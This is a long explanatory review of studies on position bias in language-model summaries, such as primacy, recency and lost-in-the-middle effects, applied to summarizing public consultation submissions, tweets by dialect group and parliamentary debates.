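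Scores also depend on how closely the surrounding text resembles the question. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 77.8 across eleven benchmarks without distractors, 70.8 with random documents and 48.0 with text written to resemble the question. In a consultation, the instruction can always go last, as in Li and colleagues' test, but the submissions all concern the same bus lane and resemble one another, much like Zhang and colleagues' math problems.

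The layout of the prompt can alter the curve even when the evidence and the question stay the same. In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) reran the 2023 test with ten documents on small open models. On a sample of 200 questions, a different prompt template cut one transformer's advantage for the first slot over the middle from 7.0 points to 0.5. A Mamba model, which works without attention, had no such advantage until the researchers put the question both before and after the documents, which produced an advantage of 10.3 points.

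The causal mask is a partial explanation. When the question comes last, the model processes every document before it sees the question. Repeating the question at the top makes it available while the model processes each document. Liu and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which models had to look up one random code among 300. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was 45.6% when the code was in the worst position, and rose to 100% when the query was also placed at the top. In the document test, the same change barely affected how accuracy varied with position, so knowing the question in advance does not remove position bias in general.

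### From finding one fact to summarizing hundreds of submissions

In all of these tests, one item in the input is relevant and one answer is right. When the city asks for a summary, all 300 submissions are relevant. A question about flooding also shares its subject with the comment that answers it, while an instruction to summarize gives the model no specific subject to match.

Tests with two relevant items give mixed results. *Reasoning on Multiple Needles In A Haystack* (2025) placed two facts 500 tokens apart in a 10,000-token input and found no clear trend by position. *Lost at the End* (2026) found a strong trend when it tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about images. With ten passages in the prompt, accuracy was 9 points higher when one passage containing the answer was in slot 1 than when two were in slots 5 and 10. If the same happened in summaries of submissions, two residents who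 made a point further down the list could have less influence than one who made it at the top. This is only a possibility, because the test used one small model answering factual questions.

The length of the passage containing the answer may also matter. Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) varied this length in *Lost in the Haystack* while keeping the distractors the same. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, found short passages less often than long ones. Their accuracy also depended more on position when the passage was short, and was highest when it came early. A resident's one-sentence comment may therefore be more affected by its position than a trade body's two-page submission.

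In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) asked models to count and compare categories across long lists of short texts. Unlike in tests that hide one fact, nearly every item affects the answer. Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. Supplying the correct category for every item raised four models' scores by only 1 to 11 points, so the main difficulty was identifying and combining the relevant items, not classifying each one. GPT-5.2, which does very well on a long-context retrieval benchmark, attempted only 32% of the questions at 256,000 tokens and got 53% of those right. Bertsch and colleagues did not move items between positions, so their results concern aggregation in general, not position bias.

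Small error rates also add up. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) found that reasoning modes help models count many items, but that accuracy still falls when a long input contains many of them. It suggests treating each item as a separate step that can fail. If a model had an independent 1% chance of missing each of the 300 submissions, it would miss three on average and catch all 300 only about 5% of the time. If misses were more common in the middle of the input, the model would disproportionately leave out submissions placed there.

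A summary also has no single right answer. A retrieval test counts every omission as an error, but a 150-word paragraph has to leave out most of what 300 people wrote, and a good one may omit the flooding. A model might correctly answer every question about the comment in slot 150 yet still favor comments near the top when summarizing. Retrieval accuracy by slot cannot reveal that preference, because the test question already determines which comment is relevant.

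## Studies that trace a summary back to its sources

To study which parts of the input a model selects, researchers match each sentence of a finished summary to the passage it seems to come from, then plot the matches by position. The city could do this with its bus-lane paragraph. If most sentences matched submissions in the first thirty slots, the chart would have a tall bar on the left.

Tracing a summary back to its sources doesn't require reordering the input or planting a fact, so researchers can use ordinary documents. But matching the summary to source passages is difficult when the model has reworded them. Even with perfect matching, a summary that draws more on some parts of the input may reflect where the important content was rather than a position bias.

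### Matching by shared words

In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) used six models: Flan-UL2, two sizes of Llama-2, Xgen-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. Their ten datasets included news, Reddit posts, chats, scientific papers, government reports and screenplays.

One study first looked for each summary's bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) in the source, which it had divided into 20 equal parts. By this measure, model-written summaries drew on the first fifth of the text much more than human-written ones did. The distribution of bigram positions differed significantly between the two kinds of summary in 51 of 55 combinations of model and dataset.

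Because a bigram can occur in several places, the researchers also matched whole sentences. For each summary, they added source sentences one at a time until the word overlap with the summary stopped rising, counting only text that fit in the model's context window. This time, the first and last tenths of the visible text had the most matches. This U shape was clear for every model on medical papers and screenplays. Several models had context windows too short for the long documents, so their visible text stopped at an arbitrary point. The way writers arrange their material does not easily explain the extra matches near that point.

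On the long datasets, summaries resembled the human ones less when the important content came later, though the strength of this effect varied by model. The average rank correlation between the content's position and ROUGE-2, a score for shared bigrams, was −0.32 for Mistral-7B but only −0.10 for GPT-3.5.

Ravaut and colleagues also built MiddleSum, a set of 225 long documents on which they tested remedies. In each document, the first sentence that matched the human summary came at least 1,200 words in. Models scored lower on MiddleSum than on random samples of the same size. But the two groups contain different documents, and texts that reach their main points late may simply be harder to summarize. Despite its name, MiddleSum can include documents whose important content is at the end, because the selection rule excludes it only from the beginning.

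In another test, the researchers replaced the middle three of five news articles with random ones, and GPT-3.5 kept 90% of its average score. They concluded that models largely ignore the middle. However, the model kept 93% of that score when given only the first and last articles. Articles about the same event overlap, so two of them may contain most of what a summary needs.

### A comment that word overlap misses

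Suppose the city's summary includes the sentence "Some residents said that parked vehicles block access for disabled people." It comes from slot 150, where a resident wrote, "My mum uses a wheelchair and can't get past the vans left on the pavement." The two sentences have no words in common. In slot 2, someone else wrote, "I want more parking for disabled people", which shares two bigrams with the summary. Bigram matching therefore attributes the summary sentence to slot 2, and the chart shows influence from the top of the list when it came from the middle.

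An embedding model can help because it turns a sentence into a vector that reflects its meaning, so "wheelchair" and "disabled" count as related. But it processes each sentence separately and may capture little more than the topic, and both comments are about disability and vehicles. A cross-encoder processes the summary sentence and the comment together and gives the pair one score. It can compare "can't get past the vans" directly with "block access", so it has a better chance of choosing slot 150. However, it needs more computation because it has to score every pair separately. If the 300 answers contain 2,400 sentences and the summary has six, that is 14,400 pairs.

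Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025), in *Not Lost After All*, used a cross-encoder to challenge the earlier findings. They are a different group from the one that measured position bias layer by layer. They checked the cross-encoder against human judgments from *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization* (Suhara and Alikaniotis, 2024), for which annotators marked the sentences in news articles that contributed to a summary. The table shows precision, the percentage of a method's matches that the annotators also marked.

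| Matching method | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bigrams | 50 | 59 |
| BERTScore (embeddings) | 69 | 72 |
| Cross-encoder | 78 | 78 |

The gap is larger on XSum, where summaries reword their sources more heavily. This is good evidence against using bigram charts, at least for news. The evidence is weaker for long inputs, because the annotated articles averaged only 10 to 12 sentences. Suhara and Alikaniotis also discarded summaries that nobody could have written from the article alone, leaving 1,211 article-summary pairs, only 238 of them from XSum.

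### Does the U shape disappear with better matching?

Rahimi and colleagues applied the cross-encoder to summaries by GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B, Phi-3, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B on six datasets. On a scale where 0 is the start of a document and 1 is the end, the content of human summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles had an average position of 0.32. The models' averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.42. The models also drew on later material more than people did on XSum and a set of chats. These results are the reverse of the bigram result on the same three datasets, and there was no U shape.

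This undermines the claim that models favor the beginning more than human writers do. It is weaker evidence against the U shape that Ravaut and colleagues found, because they matched whole sentences by shared words, a method that Rahimi and colleagues did not test. Suhara and Alikaniotis found that a similar method performed about as well as BERTScore. On XSum summaries by the model PEGASUS, the two methods had mean average precision of 0.67 and 0.69, respectively.

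The results for longer texts are mixed. On scientific papers, the models as a group drew more from the beginning and end, and less from the middle, than human summaries did. Mistral-7B took 38% of its content from the first fifth, compared with 27% for people, while Phi-3 nearly matched the human pattern. On government reports, most models were close to the human pattern. Rahimi and colleagues interpret such differences as adaptation to the type of document, but the models still underused the middle of scientific papers somewhat, even when measured with the better matching method.

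They also argue that summaries of several news articles refute "lost in the middle", partly because the median position of the content was near 0.5. The median doesn't establish this, because a summary that took half its content from the first article and half from the last could also have a median of 0.5. Their comparison of the full distributions is stronger evidence, since four of the five models (all but Mistral-7B) stayed close to the human pattern.

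Finally, Rahimi and colleagues joined two unrelated articles in both orders and asked models for the key point of each. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, the number of sentences a model used from an article changed significantly with the article's position, and it was usually higher when the article came second. Mistral-7B, for example, used an average of 4.58 sentences from a CNN/DailyMail article when it came first and 5.42 when it came second. Rahimi and colleagues call these effects modest and emphasize that models mostly chose from the same parts of each article in either order. For a consultation, though, how much a model uses from each submission matters more than which part it uses.

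### Whether the summary is accurate about the middle

A summary can mention a submission and still misreport it. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, therefore measured faithfulness, or whether the source supports what the summary states. They used MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, to score every summary sentence against each document, and assigned the sentence to the document that supported it best. Faithfulness is separate from coverage, or how much of each document the summary includes, so a summary that takes only one point from a document can still get a perfect score for it if that point is accurate.

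Wan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two Llama-3.1 models and two Mixtral models, mostly on sets of five documents or sections. On four of six datasets, summaries were generally less faithful to the middle documents than to the first or last, although the Mixtral models mainly favored the beginning. On SummHay, which has 100 documents per summary, GPT-4o and Claude Opus were less faithful to the middle, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to it.

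Word overlap cannot explain this U shape, because MiniCheck does not count shared words. Wan and colleagues also found the same trends when they repeated the analysis with SuperPAL, a trained matching model. *Summary-Source Proposition-level Alignment* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2020) had shown that SuperPAL can match statements with almost no words in common. SuperPAL also makes errors. In *Controlled Text Reduction* (2022), about 66% of the words it highlighted in source documents were also in the human highlights. However, such errors would have to vary with position to produce a false U.

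The size of the effect is less certain. Wan and colleagues put the documents most similar to a human summary first, in the middle or last, and had GPT-4o summarize the full set again. The table gives faithfulness scores for the three datasets whose documents were originally in random order.

| Dataset | Original order | Most important first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
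| Multi-XScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

On the first two datasets, a random order beat all three sorted orders, although it should score somewhere between them. Differences of about two points may therefore be noise, so there is little evidence of an effect on MultiNews. The middle did clearly worse on Multi-XScience. The difference on SummHay was much larger, and it was between first and last.

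### When the measuring model is sensitive to order

Many researchers use a large language model to judge whether a summary is faithful. The prompt usually contains all the source documents, so the model's judgments may also have a position bias. Wan and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o the same summaries with the documents in different orders and comparing its judgments with human ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones. Random guessing would score 50%.

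On MultiNews, GPT-4o scored 52.2% with the documents in their original order and 60.0% with the most relevant documents first. This 7.8-point difference was the largest across five datasets, and the smallest was 2.4 points. MultiNews had only 90 summaries, so part of its difference may be chance. The best order also varied, since on medical papers the judge did best with the most relevant sections last.

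If the city used such a judge to check its paragraph against all 300 submissions, an apparent failure to represent the submission in slot 150 could come from the judge instead of the summarizer. Wan and colleagues recommend checking the summary against each document separately and keeping the highest score, which does not depend on the order. Across eight datasets, this lowered GPT-4o's average accuracy from 64.1%, when it read everything at once, to 63.3%. Both figures are low enough that the verdict on any one summary is unreliable.

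### Conversations in English and French

Meetings and calls are a useful contrast to news because they have no headline paragraph. In *PoSum-Bench*, Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025) collected 2,273 English conversations, including council meetings, sales calls and Twitter exchanges, along with 500 French calls to the Paris transport authority. GPT-4o and ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters summarized them.

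Sun and colleagues used embeddings to find the sentences in each conversation that had the weakest match in the summary. They classified a summary as having a leading bias if these skipped sentences tended to come late in the conversation, and a recency bias if they tended to come early. The table gives the percentage of summaries with each bias, and the rest were neutral.

| Conversations | Open models, leading | Open models, recency | GPT-4o, leading | GPT-4o, recency |
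|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short English | 37–47 | 23–32 | 61 | 29 |
| Long English | 47–55 | 45–53 | 47 | 53 |
| Short French | 43–52 | 46–55 | 47 | 51 |

In short English conversations, every model favored the beginning more often than the end, and GPT-4o did so more than any of the open models. The French results were close to even. Since all the French data came from one call center, the difference could be due to the type of conversation as much as the language.

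Sun and colleagues also report that the size of the bias fell from about 1.5 in short conversations to 0.03 in long ones. They warn that this may reflect poor coverage of long texts. Another likely reason is that their formula divides by the number of skipped sentences, which is higher in long conversations. Even for artificial summaries copied entirely from the first 35% of a conversation, the score fell from 1.55 to 0.09.

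The index only compares the beginning with the end, so it cannot detect "lost in the middle" effects. A summary that skipped the whole middle could score as balanced. The artificial summaries that Sun and colleagues drew only from the middle also scored as balanced. The benchmark therefore provides evidence about primacy and recency, but does not help settle the dispute over the U shape.

### Where the important content is

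No matching method can separate position from importance when the two go together. Journalists put the main news first, and scientific papers state their aims at the start and their conclusions at the end. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) cites an experiment in which a summarizer that used only sentence positions scored 40.08 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with human summaries, compared with 41.31 for the full model, which also used the text. A news summary that draws heavily on the opening paragraphs may therefore simply be a good summary.

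Comparing models with human writers is useful only if the human summaries are a fair standard. In XSum, the "summary" is the article's own introductory sentence, which the dataset's creators removed from the text. Suhara and Alikaniotis' annotators judged that 52% of these summaries could not be written from the rest of the article. When a model's choices differ from such a reference, it is hard to tell whether the model or the reference is biased.

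Effects of length can also be mistaken for effects of position. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries of scientific papers were more informative than model summaries, by 0.18 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.54 points for the longest third. This pattern would appear if models neglected the middle of a paper, but also if they had difficulty with long texts in general.

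Consultations have a similar problem. If a residents' association submits early and its members write the most detailed comments, a fair summary may draw mostly on the top of the file. When forty people send the same template letter, all forty match a summary sentence equally well. Software that keeps the first of several equal scores will attribute the sentence to the letter nearest the top, so the chart will show a primacy effect created by the matching software. A tester can separate the effect of a submission's position from that of its content only by reordering the same texts.

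Some language models from 2023 and 2024 appear to have used or reported the middle of some long inputs less well, but results vary too much by model and type of document to support the broad claim that language models ignore the middle when they summarize. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), which covered twelve Gemma-3, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models, also found minimal effects of input position in summaries of political news. The results from MiniCheck and SuperPAL, and the cross-encoder's own results on scientific papers, don't fit the claim that the U shape came from counting shared words. None of these studies used public submissions, where hundreds of short texts answer the same question.

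## Experiments that reorder the same texts

Reordering a list leaves the content of every comment unchanged, so a systematic change in a comment's influence must come from the new order.

In an invented example, a model summarizes three comments. Based on their detail, it gives an association's comment three sentences, a shopkeeper's two and a commuter's one. It then adds one sentence for whichever comment comes first. The table shows how many sentences each comment gets in three orders.

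| Order | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Association, 4 | Shopkeeper, 2 | Commuter, 1 |
| Second | Shopkeeper, 3 | Commuter, 1 | Association, 3 |
| Third | Commuter, 2 | Association, 3 | Shopkeeper, 2 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 2 |

In the first order alone, the content of the association's comment could explain all four sentences given to it. Across the three orders, every comment appears once in every slot, so differences in content cancel out of the slot averages, leaving only the extra sentence for slot 1.

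These three orders are rotations, in which each comment moves up one place and the first goes to the end. Rotations mostly keep the same comments next to each other. The commuter's comment comes right after the shopkeeper's in two of the three orders, so if the model drops points it has just read in the previous comment, the commuter's losses could look like an effect of position. Using all six orders also balances which comments follow which, but ten texts have more than three million orders.

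### Three articles on abortion

In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) sorted 120 US news articles into 40 triplets, each with one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Articles in a triplet had similar lengths. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words for each of the six possible orders of every triplet, producing 240 summaries.

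Ma compared each summary with its three source articles using three measures. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. BERTScore uses embeddings to match words with similar meanings. SummaC estimates whether the article supports the summary's statements.

Position had a statistically significant effect only on BERTScore. The table gives the average difference in an article's BERTScore between slots, along with η², the share of all variation in the scores that position accounts for.

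| Article | Slot 1 minus slot 2 | Slot 1 minus slot 3 | Slot 2 minus slot 3 | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports abortion rights | 0.038 | 0.028 | −0.010 | 0.072 |
| Neutral | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.071 |
| Opposes abortion rights | 0.024 | 0.021 | −0.003 | 0.038 |

This is a primacy effect with no sign of a "lost in the middle" effect, since the second and third slots did not differ significantly. It appeared for all three stances, so a preference for one side of the debate cannot explain it.

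The effect is small, although η² understates it somewhat. Some articles resemble any summary of their triplet more than others do, and η² includes those differences in the total variation even though reordering cannot affect them. Ma's tests also treated these differences as noise, which made the tests less sensitive. The null results for ROUGE-L and SummaC are therefore weak evidence that order had no effect on what those measures capture. For articles supporting abortion rights, the ROUGE-L result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

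Ma interprets the BERTScore difference of 0.03 as a shift in framing, in which the model adopts more of the first article's vocabulary and line of argument, but did not measure framing directly. The difference does not show how many sentences or arguments changed. In the bus-lane consultation, one order might produce "Residents want faster buses, though shopkeepers fear losing customers", and another "Shopkeepers fear losing customers to a lane that residents hope will speed up buses". Both sentences report both views, and someone who saw only one would have no reason to suspect an order effect.

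The results do not show that Gemini left out or misreported a side, but they don't rule it out either, because SummaC is poorly suited to detecting an imbalance here. A fair summary of three opposing articles contains many statements that a given article does not support, so it scores low against each article, whatever order the articles are in.

The prompt may also have limited the effect. It told the model that the articles were for, neutral and against, and asked it to represent all sides fairly. A missing side would be much easier to detect among three texts than in a list of 300 unlabeled comments.

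### Nine models and no common direction

Ma tested one model on one topic, and other experiments suggest that primacy is not a general rule. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), a model combined five other models' answers to the same questions. In one example, it was more accurate when the stronger models' answers came last, which is consistent with recency. Because the questions had right answers, this result is better evidence of which answers the model relied on than of how it would balance opinions.

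In a broader test, Xu, Wu and Chang (*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, June 2026) gave nine models sets of two or four short videos and asked for a separate summary of each video. The videos showed cooking, household tasks, leisure activities or news. They presented each set in every rotation, so each video occupied each slot once.

The researchers measured coverage, which is the share of a human-written summary's content that the model's summary included. For a pair of videos with coverage C₁ in the first slot and C₂ in the second, their measure of directional bias is

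(C₂ − C₁) / (C₁ + C₂).

Negative values mean primacy and positive values mean recency. For four videos, a similar formula gives the first and last positions three times the weight of the middle two. The table shows the bias in percent for five of the models.

| Model | Household tasks, two short videos | Household tasks, four short videos | Leisure, two longer videos | News, two short videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
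| GPT-5.4 | −15 | +2 | +5 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | +18 | +2 | +3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +8 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −3 | +2 | +14 | +2 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −3 | +2 | −12 | −1 |

On the same pairs of household videos, GPT-5.4 favored the first video, with a score of −15, and Gemini-3.1-Pro favored the second, with a score of +18. These scores mean that the favored video accounted for about 57% and 59% of the pair's combined coverage, respectively. On news, all nine models scored close to zero. Part of the difference between news and video may come from the measurement, because Xu and colleagues scored news by matching phrases and used a language model as judge for everything else.

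Some of the large values are probably noise. Each setting had only 27 sets of videos, and the strong preferences of GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro almost vanished when the household videos were one to two minutes long instead of under a minute. The results are good evidence that order effects don't always run in the same direction, but weaker evidence that GPT-5.4 has a primacy bias.

Like Sun and colleagues' index for conversations, this directional score can miss low coverage of the middle items. With four leisure videos, InternVL3.5-14B had a directional bias of only 0.07%, but it covered the two middle videos 2.65 percentage points less than the outer two. Longer summaries did not reliably reduce this gap. In one household setting, the gap was 2.3 points when the researchers requested two sentences per video and 4.2 points when they requested six.

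Xu and colleagues also tested whether rotations were enough by rerunning Qwen3-VL-8B on the sets of four short videos in all 24 orders. The average disadvantage of being in the middle fell from 1.10 points to 0.41, so more than half of an already small effect may have come from the neighboring videos or chance.

GPT-5.4's household summaries were often vaguer for the second video. For example, a summary might mention a pit stop and loose tires without stating that the men were changing the tires. A consultation summary could similarly replace a parent's request for a crossing by the school with "concerns about safety". Checking only whether the summary mentions the topic would miss this loss of detail.

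### Tweets grouped by dialect

Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, tested what happens when texts by people with something in common are placed next to each other. None of the experiments above shows this. They used tweets on 25 topics, with 90 tweets per topic, 30 from each of three dialect groups: African-American English, Hispanic-aligned language and White-aligned language. The labels came from location and census data, so they describe language and do not identify any writer's race.

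The researchers listed the tweets in three blocks, one per dialect, and rotated the blocks so that each dialect appeared once in each position. They also used the dataset's original mixed order, which they call shuffled. Seven models wrote a five-sentence summary of each list. Two were GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, and the other five were built before the current generation of chatbots.

Olabisi and Agrawal measured how similar each summary was to each group's tweets. The gap is the highest of the three scores minus the lowest. In the table, the block columns average the published scores over the three dialects, so each dialect counts equally in every position.

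| Model | Similarity to first block | Second block | Third block | Gap between dialects, grouped | Gap, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.01 |
| PRIMERA | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.18–0.21 | 0.02 |
| LED | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.06 |
| T5 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.07–0.13 | 0.04 |
| PEGASUS | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04–0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.02–0.12 | 0.05 |
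| Claude 3 Opus | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.05–0.06 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.04 |

Six of the seven models favored the first block, whichever dialect it contained. The average gap ranged from 0.09 with African-American English first to 0.14 with White-aligned language first, compared with 0.04 for the shuffled lists. BART's input limit of about 1,000 tokens may explain some of its preference. A list of 90 tweets can exceed that limit, in which case BART would never have processed the last ones. But LED and PRIMERA, which were designed for longer inputs, showed the same pattern.

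The order of the tweets barely affected Claude 3 Opus's summaries. They were closest to the White-aligned tweets and furthest from the African-American English ones in all four lists, so the remaining gap did not come from position, and shuffling cannot correct it. The model may have favored the content of the White-aligned tweets, or the similarity measure may have scored them higher because their language was closer to the summaries' standard English.

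Standard quality checks did not reveal the shift toward the first block. The average ROUGE-L score, which compares a summary with human-written ones, was 0.14 or 0.15 for all four lists, and three other quality measures also changed little. A city that checked only whether its summary was fluent and relevant could therefore miss a large change in whose comments the summary reflected.

### How slot bias becomes group bias

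A model does not need to recognize groups to treat them unequally. Let pⱼ be the probability that a summary mentions the submission in slot j. The expected number of mentions for group g is the sum of these probabilities over the slots its members occupy:

expected mentions of g = Σ pⱼ, over every slot j that holds a member of g.

Suppose 90 people comment on the bus lane, 30 each from a commuters' group, a traders' group and a parents' group. The model mentions 50% of the submissions in the first third of the list, 20% of those in the middle third and 30% of those in the last third. If the file lists the groups in blocks, the expected mentions are:

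| Group | Slots | Calculation | Blocks | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 1–30 | 30 × 0.50 | 15 | 10 |
| Traders | 31–60 | 30 × 0.20 | 6 | 10 |
| Parents | 61–90 | 30 × 0.30 | 9 | 10 |

The commuters get two and a half times as many mentions as the traders, even if their comments are equally good. Shuffling the submissions leaves the total at 30 mentions, but each submission now has the same one-in-three chance of being mentioned before the order is drawn, so each group gets ten mentions on average. The model is as biased as before, and submissions in the middle third are still mentioned less often, but they no longer tend to come from the same group. Any single shuffle can still place more of one group near the top by chance.

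The rates in this example are invented, and real differences may be much smaller. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found no consistent trend by position for GPT-5-mini or Qwen3-30B in lists of 500 and 1,000 public comments.

Fixed rates for each slot are also a simplification. When Olabisi and Agrawal shuffled the tweets, word overlap between summaries and tweets showed no notable trend by slot, although fixed rates should have given the first tweets an advantage there too. When the tweets were grouped by dialect, the overlap was up to three times as high at the beginning for BART, LED and PRIMERA. They conclude that models favor early text only when neighboring texts share a dialect. Word overlap is a crude measure and may have missed a weaker trend, so a plain slot bias could still be part of the explanation. Either way, listing a group's tweets together made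 the imbalance worse.

### Who comments early and who comments late

Sorting submissions by arrival time can partly separate groups of commenters, though real files are rarely sorted into perfect blocks. Balla (2011), in *Public Commenting on Federal Agency Regulations*, examined comments that the US Department of Transportation and an agricultural inspection agency received between 2008 and early 2011. Half of the 100 comments from organizations arrived on the closing day or in the three days before it, compared with about a quarter of the 411 comments from individuals.

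This partial sorting would weaken a slot bias without removing it. Suppose a model mentioned 20% of the comments from those last four days and 40% of all others. It would then mention 30% of the organizations' comments, half of which arrived in those four days, and 35% of the individuals' comments, a quarter of which did. The 5-point difference between the groups is a quarter of the 20-point difference between the slots. If the model favored late comments by the same amount, the organizations would have the 5-point advantage instead.

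Balla pooled comments from many proposals, so the proportions in any one file could be quite different. About a tenth of the comments arrived after the deadline, so the rush before closing was not quite at the end of the list.

A mass campaign can make opinion differ much more sharply between the early and late submissions in a file. In 2014, the US Federal Communications Commission collected two rounds of comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Less than 1% of first-round comments clearly opposed it, according to Next TV's *Sunlight*. The Sunlight Foundation's *One group dominates the second round of net neutrality comments* (2014) analyzed about 1.6 million second-round comments and classified 60% as opposed. One organization, American Commitment, had generated 56.5% of the comments. Without its comments, opposition would have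 been about 4%.

The percentages are disputed, and the commission acknowledged that the data it had released were incomplete. Fight for the Future (2014), which campaigned for net neutrality, argued that the analysis had missed many supportive comments while counting nearly all of American Commitment's. This objection undermines the claim that opponents were a majority, but one campaign's letters still arrived in bulk in the second round, so a file sorted by date would place most of the opposition in its later part.

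Some commenters time their submissions deliberately. A late comment leaves opponents little time to reply, while an early one can influence what others write. In the *Committee on Regulation Minutes* (2011) of ACUS, the federal body that commissioned Balla's report, the committee's chair described last-day filing as strategic timing more than procrastination. Xu and colleagues warn that people could exploit position bias by placing preferred material in favored slots. If an agency always summarized comments in order of arrival, an organization that knew which end the agency's model favored could exploit that bias by choosing when to file.

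## Evidence from parliamentary debates and large comment collections

Two studies used inputs much closer to a public consultation than news articles or videos are, and they reached different conclusions about order. *Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) found that summaries of European Parliament debates often represented speakers in the middle less accurately than those at the start. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent effect of position in lists of up to 1,000 public comments. Much of the conflict probably arises because the first study checked whether a summary credits a particular person, while the second checked whether it covers a view like that person's.

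### Rebuilding each speaker's position

A debate summary has to report who said what, and a comparison between the whole summary and the whole transcript can miss mistakes about who. Cunningham and colleagues therefore test one speaker at a time:

1. The model under test writes a summary of the debate.
2. A separate model, the extractor, receives that summary and a speaker's name, but not the transcript. It rebuilds the speaker's contribution under fixed headings, such as issue, position, argument and proposal.
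3. BERTScore measures how closely the rebuilt version matches the speaker's actual contribution. Speakers whom the summary ignores score about zero.

Suppose John, Paul and Ringo debate the bus lane, and the model writes, "John supported the lane because buses run late. Paul opposed it and asked for loading bays on a side street."

| Speaker | What he said | What the extractor can rebuild | Score |
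|---|---|---|---|
| John | Supports the lane because buses run late | Supports the lane because buses run late | High |
| Paul | Opposes the lane because his customers park there | Opposes the lane and wants loading bays on a side street | Lower |
| Ringo | Wants loading bays on a side street | Nothing | About zero |

The summary includes most of the debate's content, so its overall coverage looks good, but it leaves out Ringo and attributes to Paul a proposal he never made.

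The result could depend on which model does the extracting, so the researchers had four models rebuild the same 147 speeches from seven summaries. The scores from every pair of extractors had a correlation of at least 0.74. The researchers also compared the rebuilt contributions with the summaries using BERTScore precision, which measures how well the words of the rebuilt text match words in the summary. The average was 0.80, and they conclude that low scores come mainly from the summary and not from the extraction. This is good support for comparing averages over hundreds of speeches but weaker support for judging one speaker, since a correlation of 0.74 leaves a lot of disagreement about individual scores.

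### Scores from the first speaker to the last

The current version of the study covers 50 debates with 1,242 speeches, or about 25 per debate. It tests five models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the smaller open models Phi-4 and Gemma 3. An earlier version covered 93 debates with 2,976 speeches and used older models.

Both versions estimate the effect of speaking order with a beta regression, a method for outcomes between 0 and 1. For flat summaries, the equation is

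logit(μ) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²,

where μ is the expected score and x is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The logit, ln(μ / (1 − μ)), keeps predicted scores between 0 and 1. The coefficient β₁ sets the slope at the start of the debate, and β₂ lets the curve bend.

In the earlier version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coefficients were −0.700, −1.934 and 1.407. At the midpoint, where x = 0.5, the right-hand side is

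−0.700 − 1.934 × 0.5 + 1.407 × 0.25 = −1.315,

and the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^1.315) = 0.21. The table gives the results of the same calculation for other models and positions. In the earlier version, the model first condensed each speech under fixed headings and then summarized the whole stack in one prompt. The flat summaries in the current version start from the speeches themselves.

| Model | Version and input | First speaker | Midpoint | Last speaker |
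|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Earlier, condensed speeches | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | Earlier, condensed speeches | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | Earlier, condensed speeches | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Phi-4 | Earlier, condensed speeches | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Current, full speeches | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | Current, full speeches | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

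Claude Sonnet 4's expected score fell by about 60% between the first speaker and the midpoint of the debate, reached its lowest point roughly two-thirds of the way through, and recovered only slightly by the end. In the earlier version, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 gave more weight to the last speakers and left out many in the middle altogether.

GPT-5's score, by contrast, declined gently from start to finish, which is mild primacy rather than a "lost in the middle" effect. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5 has an order bias, since its key findings include every model but GPT-5 is exempted elsewhere. The fitted values suggest a real effect for the first speakers, though a much smaller one than Claude Sonnet 4's.

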